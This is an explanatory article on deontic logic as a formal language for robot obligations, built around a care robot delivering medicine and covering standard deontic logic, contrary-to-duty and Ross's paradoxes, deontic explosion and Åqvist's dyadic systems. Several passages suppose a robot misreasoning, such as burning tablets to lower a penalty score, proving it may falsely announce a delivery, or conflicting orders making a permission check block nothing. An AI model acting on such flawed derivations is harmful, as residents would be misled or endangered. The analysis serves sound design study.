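# Deontic logics as formal languages for robot obligations and permissions

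## Why would a robot need a logic of obligation and permission?

Deontic logic is the logic of statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Logicians write these statements in a formal language and work out which follow from others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), writers in the Islamic world were comparing duty with necessity by the tenth century, and European writers were doing so before the fourteenth. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published a symbolic system in 1926, and the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work made the subject a full branch of symbolic logic.

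The proposal to build robots on such a language dates from autumn 2005, when AAAI, a learned society for artificial intelligence, held a symposium on machine ethics, the study of how machines should behave towards people and one another. The contents list (AAAI 2005) includes a paper on robots and deontic logic, along with a plan for a utilitarian robot, a paper on deontological machine ethics and a suggestion to use statistics as a safety valve. A year later, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello 2006) restated the deontic-logic proposal for a wider readership. It promised robots that perform an action only if there is a proof, in a deontic logic that people have selected, that the action is permissible. The aim was to prove that robots take only permissible actions and that they perform all the relevant actions that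 are obligatory for them, subject to ties and conflicts among the available actions. One reason for wanting proofs was trust, because software can pass every test so far and fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that fits its premises. The premises can still be false, so a robot that has mistaken one resident for another can have a valid proof that it may hand over the wrong tablets.

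### The undelivered medicine

A small case shows what such a logic has to cope with. A care robot works in a residential home, and one of the residents takes a medicine at eight in the morning. Four sentences describe the situation:

- The robot ought to bring the resident her eight o'clock medicine.
- If the robot will bring it, it ought to tell her that it is coming.
- If the robot will not bring it, it ought not to tell her that it is coming.
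- This morning the robot does not bring it.

The sentences in the list look consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The rule against false announcements exists because a resident who hears that her medicine is coming will wait for it and not ring for a nurse. Logicians call a rule like this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when somebody has failed in another duty.

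The pattern comes from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who in 1963 wrote about a man named Jones who ought to go and help his neighbours. Bringsjord and colleagues retold it with a surgeon and a lifesaving operation, and *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has a version with a manager who ought to review a budget. Logicians have worked on the pattern for more than sixty years because the most obvious translation of its four sentences into standard deontic logic, the best-known system, yields a contradiction. Bringsjord and colleagues listed it first among the problems that threatened their proposal. Their two conditions describe robots that never fail, and don't cover situations in which a human or robot has already failed.

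Something close to this robot has existed. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes programming a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to walk to a patient, bring a medicine, remind the patient to take it and e-mail an overseer if necessary. The overseer, typically a physician, entered figures such as the greatest harm that a missed dose could do and how long that harm would take to occur. From these the program calculated how far each option satisfied or violated three duties: to benefit the patient, to prevent harm and to respect the patient's autonomy. A machine-learning algorithm had derived the principle for ranking the options from cases that people had already judged. The program therefore weighed duties against each other without proving whether any action was permissible. None of the three duties directly covers what a robot may tell a patient after it has failed to come.

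### Obligations, goals and hard constraints

An engineer might ask why the delivery needs an obligation at all, since planning software already works with goals and constraints.

A goal is a state that a planner tries to reach. If it becomes unreachable, the planner can drop it and take up another, and the old goal no longer matters. An obligation can also conflict with a goal. The robot may have the goal of finishing its round quickly, but its obligation to stop and talk to residents slows it down. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps goals and obligations separate. The agent learns from numerical rewards how to accomplish a mission, and norms limit the policies (ways of choosing actions) that it may use. The algorithm looks for the policy that best accomplishes the mission among those that satisfy the norms.

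Norms in that design are hard constraints that remove options. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) calls an agent under such constraints "regimented", meaning that it has no choice but to follow the norms. This works well enough for the rule against false announcements, but it works for the rule "medicine by eight" only until eight o'clock. If the medicine has not arrived by then, every plan still open to the robot breaks the rule, so a planner that treats the rule as a hard constraint must reject them all. It cannot rank failing and keeping quiet above failing and announcing a delivery. The agents in the 2017 paper also consider plans that violate norms, and choose by comparing the importance of the norms and of the goals.

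An obligation, unlike a hard constraint, still holds after it is violated. The robot ought to have brought the medicine, and it is also true that it did not. The failure also changes what the robot should do next, because the rule against false announcements now applies. Legislators often write rules of this kind. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies duties in the European Union's AI law that arise only after another duty is breached. In one example, the new duty falls on a different party. When a notified body (an organisation that assesses AI systems) breaks its obligations, the notifying authority that supervises it must act. In the care home, the equivalent would be a nurse who has to step in when the robot fails.

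Simple arithmetic captures part of this. The agent in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) attaches a positive weight to each norm and adds up the weights of the norms that a decision would break. Suppose that failing to bring the medicine weighs 5 and a false announcement weighs 1. Failing silently then gives a total of 5, and failing with a false announcement gives 6. The agent prefers silence for any positive weights, because a second violation always adds to the total. When several norms interact, the result does depend on the weights, and somebody has to choose weights that match the intended priorities. The total also does not show which rule the robot broke.

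### Language, proof and models

Bringsjord and colleagues describe a logic as having a syntax (a language and rules of proof), a semantics (an account of when sentences are true) and a body of theorems about how the two relate.

The language determines which strings of symbols are sentences. Let *b* stand for "the robot brings the medicine" and *t* for "the robot tells the resident that the medicine is coming". The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then", so the formula *b* → *t* means "if the robot brings the medicine, it tells the resident that the medicine is coming".

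Rules of proof let a reasoner derive new sentences from those it already has using only their form, so a computer can apply them. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, gives *t* from *b* and *b* → *t*. A sentence is provable from some premises if a finite series of such steps reaches it. The sign ⊢ means that the sentence after it is provable from the premises before it, as in *b*, *b* → *t* ⊢ *t*, and ⊬ means that it is not.

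A model is a possible situation, with enough detail to settle whether each sentence of the language is true or false in it. For this small language, a model is a choice of "true" or "false" for *b* and for *t*. For instance, in the model where *b* is false and *t* is true, *b* ∧ *t* is false, but *b* → *t* is true because logicians count an "if … then" sentence of this sort as true whenever its "if" part is false.

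Logicians usually show that a conclusion is not provable from some premises by finding a counter-model, which is a model where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The model just described shows that *b* cannot be proved from *t* and *b* → *t*, because both premises are true in it and *b* is false. In the care home, this is the worst outcome, since the resident has heard that her medicine is coming and it is not. The step from a counter-model to ⊬ relies on soundness, the theorem that whatever the logic's rules can prove from some premises is true in every model where those premises are true.

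A robot's designer needs to distinguish "not provable" from "provably false". Under the definitions in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), an agent breaks an obligation to bring about *p* if the obligation applies and the agent's knowledge base (the store of facts it reasons from) does not entail *p*, even if *p* is not provably false. It breaks a prohibition on *p* only if the knowledge base entails *p*. Missing information therefore counts against the agent for obligations and in its favor for prohibitions. A care robot that delivered the medicine but did not log it would count as having broken its obligation, while one that made a forbidden announcement without logging it would not count as having broken the prohibition.

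### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden, optional

Deontic logic adds operators to this language. O *p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", P *p* means "it is permitted that *p*", and F *p* means "it is forbidden that *p*". Most logicians take O as basic and define the others in terms of it.

| Status | Definition | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | O *p* | bringing the medicine |
| Permitted | P *p* = ¬O¬*p* (the opposite is not obligatory) | bringing the medicine, or wishing the resident good morning |
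| Forbidden | F *p* = O¬*p* (the opposite is obligatory) | announcing a medicine that is not coming |
| Optional | ¬O *p* ∧ ¬O¬*p* (neither it nor its opposite is obligatory) | wishing the resident good morning |

One could equally start from permission and define O *p* as ¬P¬*p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this scheme, or minor variants of it, to William of Ockham and finds it quite explicitly in Leibniz. The scheme sorts everything into exactly one of three classes (obligatory, optional, forbidden), but only if obligations never conflict. If a nurse orders the robot to bring the medicine, a pharmacist orders it not to, and both orders are binding, then O *b* and O¬*b* both hold, and the delivery is both obligatory and forbidden.

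These definitions copy the ones for necessity and possibility, with "obligatory" in place of "necessary". But what is obligatory may fail to happen, whereas whatever is necessarily true is true. A usable deontic logic therefore must not allow *b* to be inferred from O *b*, and the undelivered medicine is the counter-model.

Ordinary English does not fit the scheme in the table exactly. An optional act can still matter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attending a staff meeting may be optional without being a matter of indifference. "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice, yet it becomes a contradiction if "ought" is translated as O and "can" as P. O behaves more like "must", although writers in the field, including Chisholm, usually say "ought". For a robot, the definition of permission needs the most care. It equates permission with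 the absence of a contrary obligation, but leaves open whether a gap in the robot's rule book counts as such an absence.

### What ought to be, and what the robot ought to do

"It ought to be the case that the resident has her medicine by eight" doesn't specify who has to act, so a nurse or a visiting daughter could make it true. "The robot ought to bring the resident her medicine" assigns the job to the robot. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that standard deontic logic can express only the first kind of statement, because its obligation operator O applies to states of affairs and doesn't represent agents or actions.

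An obligation not to do something differs from an obligation to ensure that it isn't done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a woman called Jane Doe and a candle. If Jane ought not to light the candle, she complies by leaving it alone, even if someone else lights it. If she ought to bring it about that the candle is not lit, she may have to lock it in a box. Similarly, a robot that ought not to wake a sleeping care-home resident can stand by while a cleaner starts the vacuum, but a robot that ought to see to it that nobody wakes her has to stop the cleaner. The rule "residents must not be woken before seven" could mean either. Philosophers also dispute whether "the robot ought to bring the medicine" means the same as "it ought to be that the robot brings the medicine".

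### Norms and statements about norms

When an official with the right authority says "You may park here for one hour," she grants a permission that did not exist before. A passer-by who says the same words reports a regulation already in force, and he may be wrong. The official's permission is a norm, which on a widespread view is neither true nor false, while the passer-by's report is a statement about a norm and is true or false like any other statement.

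The distinction between norms and statements about norms matters because logic is about what follows from what, and on the usual account only things that can be true or false follow from one another. If norms are neither, there should be no logic of norms, yet some norms seem to follow from others. This is Jørgensen's dilemma, named after the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen. A common response is to restrict deontic logic to statements about norms, so that O *p* is true if the norms in force require *p*. It remains open whether a set of rules that requires *p* and also requires *q* thereby requires both together. Some philosophers doubt that the distinction is so sharp, since an official who grants a permission may at the same time make it true that the permission exists.

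In the care home, a nurse who orders the eight o'clock medicine creates a norm, while the formula O *b* in the robot's memory is a statement that the norm is in force. If she cancels the order at half past seven and nobody updates the robot, the formula becomes false, but the robot can still validly derive from it that it must bring the medicine.

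## What can standard deontic logic express, and where does it fail?

Standard deontic logic (SDL) began as a smaller system in von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951). Its operators applied to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, and von Wright took permission as basic. He called an act forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if leaving it undone is forbidden. Two principles governed permission. An agent may do "A or B" exactly when it may do at least one of the two, and for any act, at least one of doing it and leaving it undone is permitted. From these principles he built a truth-table test that decides whether a given formula of his language is a logical truth.

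Von Wright could use an obligatory conditional, O(*A* → *B*), to express that one act commits an agent to another, as promising commits one to keeping the promise. But his grammar did not allow formulas that combine plain facts with obligations, such as ¬*b* → O¬*t*, the obvious way to write "if the robot does not bring the medicine, it ought not to tell the resident that it is coming".

According to Hilpinen and McNamara's *Deontic Logic: A Historical Survey and Introduction* (2012), two changes turned von Wright's system into SDL. Logicians, apparently beginning with Arthur Prior in 1955, let O apply to whole sentences, which allowed mixed formulas and nested ones such as O O *p*. They also added a rule that makes every logical truth obligatory. Von Wright had considered this rule and declined to adopt it, because he found nothing in ordinary language or logic to settle whether an act that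 nobody can fail to perform, such as either repaying a loan or not repaying it, is obligatory. Few people minded the addition, because in his own system such an act is obligatory if anything else is, so the rule excludes only codes under which nothing is obligatory.

The name "standard" is misleading. Hilpinen and McNamara think most researchers reject at least one of the system's principles on some common reading of O. Broersen, Gabbay, Herzig and colleagues (2013), in a survey chapter also titled *Deontic Logic*, write that the system no longer counts as a standard. Logicians still compare other deontic logics with it.

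### Axioms and rules

SDL contains ordinary propositional logic, the logic of ¬, ∧, → and ∨ ("or"). A theorem is a sentence that is provable from no premises at all, which logicians write as ⊢ *p* with nothing to the left of the sign. There are three kinds of axiom and two rules:

- **Axiom 1:** every tautology, that is, every formula that is true whatever the truth of its parts, such as *b* ∨ ¬*b*.
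- **Axiom 2:** O(*p* → *q*) → (O *p* → O *q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- **Axiom 3:** O *p* → ¬O¬*p*. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- **Modus ponens:** from *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*.
- **Necessitation:** if ⊢ *p*, then ⊢ O *p*.

Necessitation is easy to misuse because it lets us put O only in front of theorems. If the robot's log contains ¬*b*, then ¬*b* is provable from the log, but it is not a theorem. A programmer who implemented the rule as "whatever the database contains is obligatory" would build a robot that, after failing to bring the medicine, concludes that it ought not to have brought it. Bringsjord and colleagues warn against this mistake.

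*Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) makes this mistake. It discusses a rule that a holiday cottage must have no fence, a rule that any fence must be white, and a cottage that has a fence. The survey derives a contradiction by using necessitation to move from "there is a fence" to "there ought to be a fence", which is invalid. The three sentences are still inconsistent in SDL if "there is a white fence" means "there is a fence and it is white". An obligation to have a white fence then includes an obligation to have a fence, which conflicts with the first rule.

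### Ideal states

A model of SDL contains a set of states of affairs, usually called possible worlds, and specifies which states are acceptable, or ideal, relative to each one. O *p* is true at a state if *p* is true in all the states acceptable to it, P *p* if *p* is true in at least one of them, and F *p* if *p* is true in none. The only requirement is that every state has at least one acceptable state. This makes axiom 3 true, since *p* and ¬*p* cannot both hold in an acceptable state.

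*b* does not follow from O *b*, because the actual state need not be acceptable. For example, a model can have a single acceptable state, in which the robot brings the medicine and announces it, while in the actual state the robot does neither. The same model shows why necessitation cannot be used to infer O¬*b* from ¬*b*, since ¬*b* is true in it and O¬*b* is false.

SDL also lacks a theorem that many people would expect, O(O *p* → *p*), or roughly "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled". The formula can fail because a model can include an acceptable state that is not acceptable relative to itself, so an obligation can hold in that state and go unfulfilled. Logicians who want the formula have to add it as an axiom, which corresponds to requiring that every acceptable state be acceptable relative to itself.

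### What the care robot can derive

SDL can do a modest amount of useful work. Suppose that the medicine is in a locked cabinet, and let *u* stand for "the robot unlocks the cabinet". The designer supplies the first two lines:

1. O *b* (premise)
2. O(*b* → *u*) (premise)
3. O(*b* → *u*) → (O *b* → O *u*) (axiom 2)
4. O *b* → O *u* (from 2 and 3)
5. O *u* (from 1 and 4)
6. O *u* → ¬O¬*u* (axiom 3)
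7. ¬O¬*u*, which is P *u* (from 5 and 6)

A robot that may act only when it can prove an action is permitted can now prove that it may open the cabinet, although nobody wrote a rule permitting this. Line 2 has to be a premise because necessitation applies only to theorems, and "The robot cannot bring the medicine without unlocking the cabinet" is a fact about the building.

A different formulation of SDL makes facts like this easier to use. In the 1950s Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently proposed defining obligation in terms of necessity. In Kanger's version O *p* means □(*d* → *p*), where □ means "necessarily" and *d* means "all normative demands are met". Anderson instead used a constant for violation, so O *p* means that a violation necessarily occurs without *p*. If all demands can be met together, every theorem of SDL follows from Kanger's definition. The designer can write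 the fact about the cabinet as □(*b* → *u*), which together with O *b* gives O *u*.

### The false announcement

The four sentences about the undelivered medicine have this natural translation, on the pattern that Bringsjord and colleagues use for their surgeon:

1. O *b* (the robot ought to bring the medicine)
2. O(*b* → *t*) (it ought to be that, if the robot brings it, it tells the resident)
3. ¬*b* → O¬*t* (if the robot does not bring it, it ought not to tell her)
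4. ¬*b* (the robot does not bring it)

The contradiction takes four more lines:

5. O *b* → O *t* (from 2, by axiom 2)
6. O *t* (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬*t* (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬*t* (from 6, by axiom 3)

Lines 1 and 2 imply that the announcement occurs in every ideal state, lines 3 and 4 imply that it occurs in none, and there must be at least one ideal state. Line 8 is also the formula P *t*, so a robot that has failed to bring the medicine and looks only for a proof of permission can find a proof that it may tell the resident that the medicine is on its way.

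The second and third sentences have different forms in this translation, with O in front of the whole conditional in one and inside the conditional in the other. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences redundant.

Suppose first that the third sentence becomes O(¬*b* → ¬*t*). The formula *b* → (¬*b* → ¬*t*) is a tautology, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. Necessitation gives O(*b* → (¬*b* → ¬*t*)), and axiom 2 then gives O *b* → O(¬*b* → ¬*t*). The rule against false announcements now follows from the duty to bring the medicine, which it should not. The same steps derive O(¬*b* → *t*), which requires the robot to announce a delivery whenever it is not making one.

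If the second sentence instead becomes *b* → O *t*, it follows from ¬*b* alone, again because the "if" part is false. The same is true of *b* → O¬*t*, so one morning's failure would prove both the announcement rule and its opposite. If we make both changes, both sentences become redundant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports virtually universal agreement with Chisholm that no combination of O and the ordinary "if … then" captures the third sentence. SDL lacks an expression that the rule needs, so a more careful translation would not help. Logicians disagree about how to fix this, but most add a conditional obligation, O(*q* | *p*), that they do not define using O and →.

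### Bring it or burn it

The philosopher Alf Ross published the second problem in 1941, using an example about posting a letter. Let *r* stand for "the robot burns the medicine". The formula *b* → (*b* ∨ *r*) is a tautology, so necessitation and axiom 2 give O *b* → O(*b* ∨ *r*). That is, if the robot ought to bring the medicine, it ought to bring it or burn it. This is an instance of inheritance, the principle that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory.

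A planner given only the derived obligation as its goal could satisfy it by burning the tablets, and might well do so if the incinerator were nearer than the resident's room. If it had to satisfy the whole list, it would not burn them, because the list still includes O *b*. Any plan that satisfies O *b* also satisfies the derived obligation.

The problem returns when delivery is no longer possible and the planner scores plans by the obligations they break. Suppose each broken obligation adds a penalty of 1. Doing nothing breaks both O *b* and O(*b* ∨ *r*), for a penalty of 2, whereas burning the tablets breaks only O *b*, for a penalty of 1, so the planner burns them. An explicit ban on burning raises the penalty for burning to 2, which only ties it with doing nothing. The designer can avoid this by scoring only the orders that people gave, not the obligations the prover derived from them.

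That remedy fits the most common defence of SDL, which holds that the derivation is correct and the mistake lies in how its conclusion is used. Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen argued in 1971 that Ross's paradox rests on an elementary confusion. Héctor-Neri Castañeda attributed the oddity to the conventions of conversation, since nobody who knows that John ought to post the letter would say merely that he ought to post it or burn it. Others, including Frank Jackson, Lou Goble and Sven Ove Hansson, blame the logic and have built systems without inheritance.

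Critics of inheritance have another counterexample besides Ross's. Stephen Langton, who died in 1228, pointed out that a man can visit his sick father only if his father is sick, yet a man who wills to visit his sick father does not will the sickness. Hilpinen and McNamara get the counterexample by replacing "wills" with "ought". In the care home, "the robot ought to help the resident, who has fallen" becomes O(*h* ∧ *f*), which entails O *f*, meaning that the resident ought to have fallen. A robot that treated derived obligations as goals would then have a reason to make her fall.

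Castañeda and James Tomberlin answer that the puzzle is about conditional obligation. On their view, the fall is the circumstance in which the duty to help arises, not something that ought to happen, so the translation is mistaken. This seems right for the fallen resident, and a robot's designer can often tell the circumstances from the task.

A robot that gave up inheritance altogether could not draw some basic conclusions from its orders. If a nurse tells it to bring the medicine and a glass of water, the order has the form O(*b* ∧ *w*), and the robot needs inheritance to derive O *b*, the obligation to bring the medicine. Some logics weaken inheritance, but for a robot it is probably simpler to keep the full principle and use derived obligations only for checking plans.

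### Two orders that conflict

If a nurse orders the delivery and a pharmacist forbids it, a designer might write both orders into the robot's premises as O *b* and O¬*b*. By Axiom 3, O *b* implies ¬O¬*b*, which contradicts O¬*b*. In propositional logic a contradiction implies every formula, so the robot's premises do too.

Dropping axiom 3 does not help much. Let *q* be any sentence at all, for instance "the robot unlocks the front door at midnight":

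1. O *b* (the nurse's order)
2. O¬*b* (the pharmacist's order)
3. O(¬*b* → (*b* → *q*)) (necessitation, applied to a tautology)
4. O(*b* → *q*) (from 2 and 3, by axiom 2)
5. O *q* (from 1 and 4, by axiom 2)

Logicians call this deontic explosion, because one conflict makes everything obligatory. If axiom 3 is kept, the robot can also prove P *q* for every *q*, so a safeguard that requires a proof of permission before each action won't block any action. An ordinary disagreement between two members of staff about one dose may be enough to cause this.

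Von Wright would have rejected the premises, because he thought that in ordinary language we cannot call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. He built this into his principle that, for any act, the act or its omission is permitted. But he added that an act can be obligatory under one moral code and forbidden under another, which suggests keeping the nurse's orders separate from the pharmacist's.

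Other defenders of SDL rely on a distinction that W. D. Ross made famous in the 1930s. A prima facie obligation is one that other obligations can outweigh, and an all-things-considered obligation is what remains after the weighing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody has promised to meet a friend for lunch, but their child starts to choke. Both prima facie obligations exist, but only the one to the child is an all-things-considered obligation. If SDL describes only all-things-considered obligations, the care home's designer made a mistake in translation by writing the orders as though somebody had already weighed them. The weighing then has to happen outside SDL, which has no formula for one obligation overriding another. Broersen and colleagues describe several proposals that rank norms by priority. They treat it as an open question whether non-monotonic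 reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, suits obligations.

Critics reply that some conflicts survive the weighing. A person who under pressure promises one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to meet him may owe both equally. For these cases there are logics that tolerate conflict, and they fall into three families:

- Some give up aggregation, the step from O *p* and O *q* to O(*p* ∧ *q*).
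- Some weaken inheritance.
- Some change the underlying propositional logic so that a contradiction no longer implies everything.

Each of these changes also blocks harmless inferences. Suppose the robot still has conflicting orders about the medicine. It also ought to visit another resident, and it ought to be that if it visits him, it gives him his post. The post has nothing to do with the medicine, yet in all three families the robot can no longer derive that it ought to give him the post. Adaptive logics are designed to avoid this by suspending a principle of SDL only for the obligations that conflict.

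Many conflicts in a care home would be less direct. For example, two residents in different wings might both need their medicine at eight when there is only one robot. The two obligations are consistent in SDL alone, because there can be an ideal state in which both residents get their medicine on time. A contradiction arises if the designer adds the principle that ought implies can. By aggregation, the robot ought to make both deliveries, so by the new principle it can make both, but in fact it cannot.

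A theorem of von Wright's system forbids any act that commits an agent to a choice between forbidden alternatives. So if accepting the second delivery left the robot with only forbidden options, accepting it was forbidden. Von Wright credits Peter Geach with observing that Thomas Aquinas held a similar view, that a person can face such a choice only because of his own earlier wrong act. But von Wright's logic does not help once the robot is trapped, because another of its theorems rules out any obligation to choose between forbidden alternatives.

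### A duty without an agent

The letter *b* abbreviates "the robot brings the medicine", so only the key that defines *b* mentions the robot, and the formula O *b* has no symbol for it. To a theorem prover, O *b* has the same form as "it ought to rain".

Suppose a home has two robots, and let *b*₁ mean that the first robot brings the medicine and *b*₂ that the second one does. The order "one of you must bring it" becomes O(*b*₁ ∨ *b*₂), which implies neither O *b*₁ nor O *b*₂. Each robot can check for its own obligations, correctly find none, and leave the medicine in the cabinet. SDL cannot express that the two robots are jointly obliged to deliver the medicine or that one must act if the other does not.

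Hilpinen and McNamara defend the logic by arguing that if the sentences after O describe actions, its formulas can be read as statements about either what ought to be or what agents ought to do. This defence draws on an older analysis, named after Alexius Meinong and Chisholm, on which what Jane ought to do is whatever it ought to be that she does. On that view, a good translation is enough to express what agents ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues consider the analysis inadequate for robots and turn to a logic by John Horty, which has a separate operator for what an agent ought to see to.

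A single letter also cannot distinguish one act from two. In SDL, *b* is true whether the robot delivers the medicine once or five times. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1957 that deontic formulas should quantify over individual acts, so that "the robot ought to deliver the medicine" becomes "it ought to be that there is an act of the robot's that is a delivery". This version shows that the order sets no upper limit on deliveries, although a second might be an overdose. In Hintikka's notation, the designer can add the missing rule, "no more than one delivery".

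The formula also leaves out the time, eight o'clock. Broersen and colleagues distinguish the time at which an obligation holds from the time to which it applies. For example, somebody can have an obligation today to be at the dentist's tomorrow. Similarly, at half past seven the robot already has an obligation that applies at eight. O *b* records neither time, so the same formula could stand for tomorrow's dose or for one that the resident missed yesterday.

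## What should a robot do once a rule has been broken?

Standard deontic logic only divides states of affairs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it cannot rank a silent failure as better than a failure with a false announcement. In 1969 the Swedish logician Bengt Hansson proposed ranking states from better to worse, much as rational choice theorists rank options.

His obligation operator is dyadic, meaning that it takes two arguments. O(*q* | *p*) means "given *p*, it is obligatory that *q*", and it is true if *q* is true in all the best *p*-states. A *p*-state is a state where *p* is true, and it is one of the best if no other *p*-state is better. The unconditional O *q* is short for O(*q* | ⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology. Since ⊤ is true in every state, O *q* is true if *q* is true in all the best states overall.

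### Ranking the four outcomes

Delivery (*b*) and announcement (*t*) give four possible states. Here is one way to rank them:

| Rank | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *b* ∧ *t* | The robot announces the medicine and brings it |
| 2 | *b* ∧ ¬*t* | It brings the medicine unannounced |
| 2 | ¬*b* ∧ ¬*t* | It fails and keeps quiet |
| 3 | ¬*b* ∧ *t* | It announces the medicine and does not bring it |

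All four sentences of the case are true together under this ranking:

- **O *b*:** the best state overall is *b* ∧ *t*, and *b* is true in it.
- **O(*t* | *b*):** of the two states where the robot brings the medicine, the announced delivery is better, and *t* is true in it.
- **O(¬*t* | ¬*b*):** of the two states where it does not, the silent failure is better, and *t* is false in it.
- **¬*b*:** the actual state is the silent failure.

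The four sentences are also independent, which they were not in any of the consistent translations into SDL. For example, if the unannounced delivery moves to the top of the table, O(*t* | *b*) becomes false and the other three sentences stay true. If the false announcement moves up to the same level as the silent failure, only O(¬*t* | ¬*b*) becomes false. Both conditional rules also have the same form here.

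The rules do not force the tie at rank 2, and it gives a bad result if the robot's loudspeaker is broken and it cannot announce anything. The best states without an announcement are then the unannounced delivery and the silent failure, and the robot brings the medicine only in the first. O(*b* | ¬*t*) is therefore false, so a robot with a broken loudspeaker has no obligation to deliver. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) uses four separate ranks for a case with the same structure. In the care home, this would put the unannounced delivery above the silent failure and make O(*b* | ¬*t*) true.

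A theorem prover has only the rules, not the ranking the designer had in mind, so it can prove only what is true under every ranking that fits the rules. The ranking in the table above fits them but makes O(*b* | ¬*t*) false, which means the prover cannot prove this obligation until the designer adds it as a fourth rule. The rest of this section assumes that the designer has done so.

### Adding to the condition

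An ordinary "if *p*, then *q*" implies "if *p* and *r*, then *q*". Logicians call this step strengthening the antecedent, and it is not valid for O(*q* | *p*). The extra condition *r* can exclude the best states where *p* holds, and *q* may be false in the best of those that remain. In the medicine case, O *b* is true but O(*b* | ¬*b*) is false, because the robot does not bring the medicine in any state where ¬*b* holds.

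Because strengthening fails, the designer can also write exceptions to a rule. Let *c* stand for "a doctor has cancelled the dose". The designer can write both O *b* and O(¬*b* | *c*). If strengthening held, O *b* would imply O(*b* | *c*), which conflicts with the exception.

However, the two rules together imply O¬*c*, that the doctor ought not to have cancelled the dose, so a legitimate exception counts as a lapse in this logic. Suppose *c* were true in one of the best states overall. That state would also be one of the best *c*-states, where the robot does not bring the medicine. But O*b* requires the robot to bring the medicine in every best state, so *c* must be false in all of them.

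Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss the same difficulty of telling exceptions from violations, using holiday-cottage regulations that forbid fences but require one near a cliff. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, accept that ranking states by goodness gives only a minimal account of exceptions, and that a better account would also rank them by how normal they are. A designer who can list the exceptions in advance can more simply write the main rule as O(*b* | ¬*c*), so that O¬*c* no longer follows.

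### Åqvist's systems

The Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist turned Hansson's idea into formal systems with axioms. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) traces three of them, E, F and G, to his work of 1987. Their language also contains □*p*, "it is settled that *p*", which is true if *p* is true in every state of the model. The systems differ in what they require of the ranking. The table follows *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (Rozplokhas, 2024), which includes F+(CM), a later addition to the family.

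| System | Requirement on the ranking | What one may add to the condition of O(*q* \| *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| E | None | Nothing in general |
| F | If *p* is possible, there is a best *p*-state | Nothing in general |
| F+(CM) | "At least as good as" is transitive, and every *p*-state either is one of the best or has a best one above it | Anything obligatory given *p* |
| G | As for F+(CM), and any two states are comparable | Anything permitted given *p* |

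E allows a ranking to run in a circle. Staff might produce such a ranking by comparing three delivery rounds two at a time, on different grounds each time. If the first round is better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first, no round is best. "All the best rounds are such that *q*" is then true for every *q*, because there are no best rounds, so everything is obligatory. F rules this out, and in F, O(*q* | *p*) and O(¬*q* | *p*) cannot both be true if *p* is possible.

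The last column matters for everyday use. Let *m* stand for "the robot wishes the resident good morning", which is permitted. In G, O *b* and P *m* together imply O(*b* | *m*), so the robot must still bring the medicine if it greets the resident. This does not follow in the other three systems, because the ranking may contain a state with a greeting and no medicine that cannot be compared with the good states that include a greeting. In those systems, the designer would have to write a separate rule for every harmless circumstance. G avoids this only by requiring that any two states be comparable, including one where Mr A misses his heart tablets and one where Mrs B misses her insulin.

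### Two kinds of detachment

The robot has failed, and its rules include O(¬*t* | ¬*b*). A program that looks for something to do needs an unconditional instruction, in this case O¬*t*. Logicians call the step from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one detachment, and there are two kinds:

- **Factual detachment:** from *p* and O(*q* | *p*), infer O *q*.
- **Deontic detachment:** from O *p* and O(*q* | *p*), infer O *q*.

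Factual detachment would give the robot O¬*t*, but it is not valid in Åqvist's systems. O¬*t* concerns the best states overall, and the robot makes its announcement in the best state, even though the actual state is a different one. Deontic detachment is valid even in E, and it gives the opposite instruction:

1. O *b* (rule)
2. O(*t* | *b*) (rule)
3. O(*b* → *t*) (from 2, by the axiom O(*r* | *p* ∧ *q*) → O(*q* → *r* | *p*), with ⊤ for *p*)
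4. O *t* (from 1 and 3, by the axiom that matches axiom 2 of SDL)

There is no contradiction here, which is an improvement on SDL. But after failing to bring the medicine, a robot that consults only its unconditional obligations still concludes that it ought to announce the delivery.

Adding factual detachment would bring back the earlier problem, since the robot would then have both O *t* and O¬*t*. That is a contradiction in F and G. E has no axiom against conflicting obligations, but in E the pair makes everything obligatory, as it does in SDL without axiom 3.

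According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers therefore chose one kind of detachment and restricted or rejected the other. Those who favour factual detachment usually analyse O(*q* | *p*) as a special conditional with an ordinary obligation in its "then" part. They regard "if the robot brings the medicine, it ought to tell her" as a rule for ideal circumstances, which implies nothing about a morning when the robot does not come. Those who favour deontic detachment reply that failing in one duty does not excuse anybody from the duties that depend on it. If Jones must help his neighbours, and must tell them if he helps, then he must tell them, even if he will do neither. They have difficulty explaining what a conditional rule is for if nobody can ever detach its second half.

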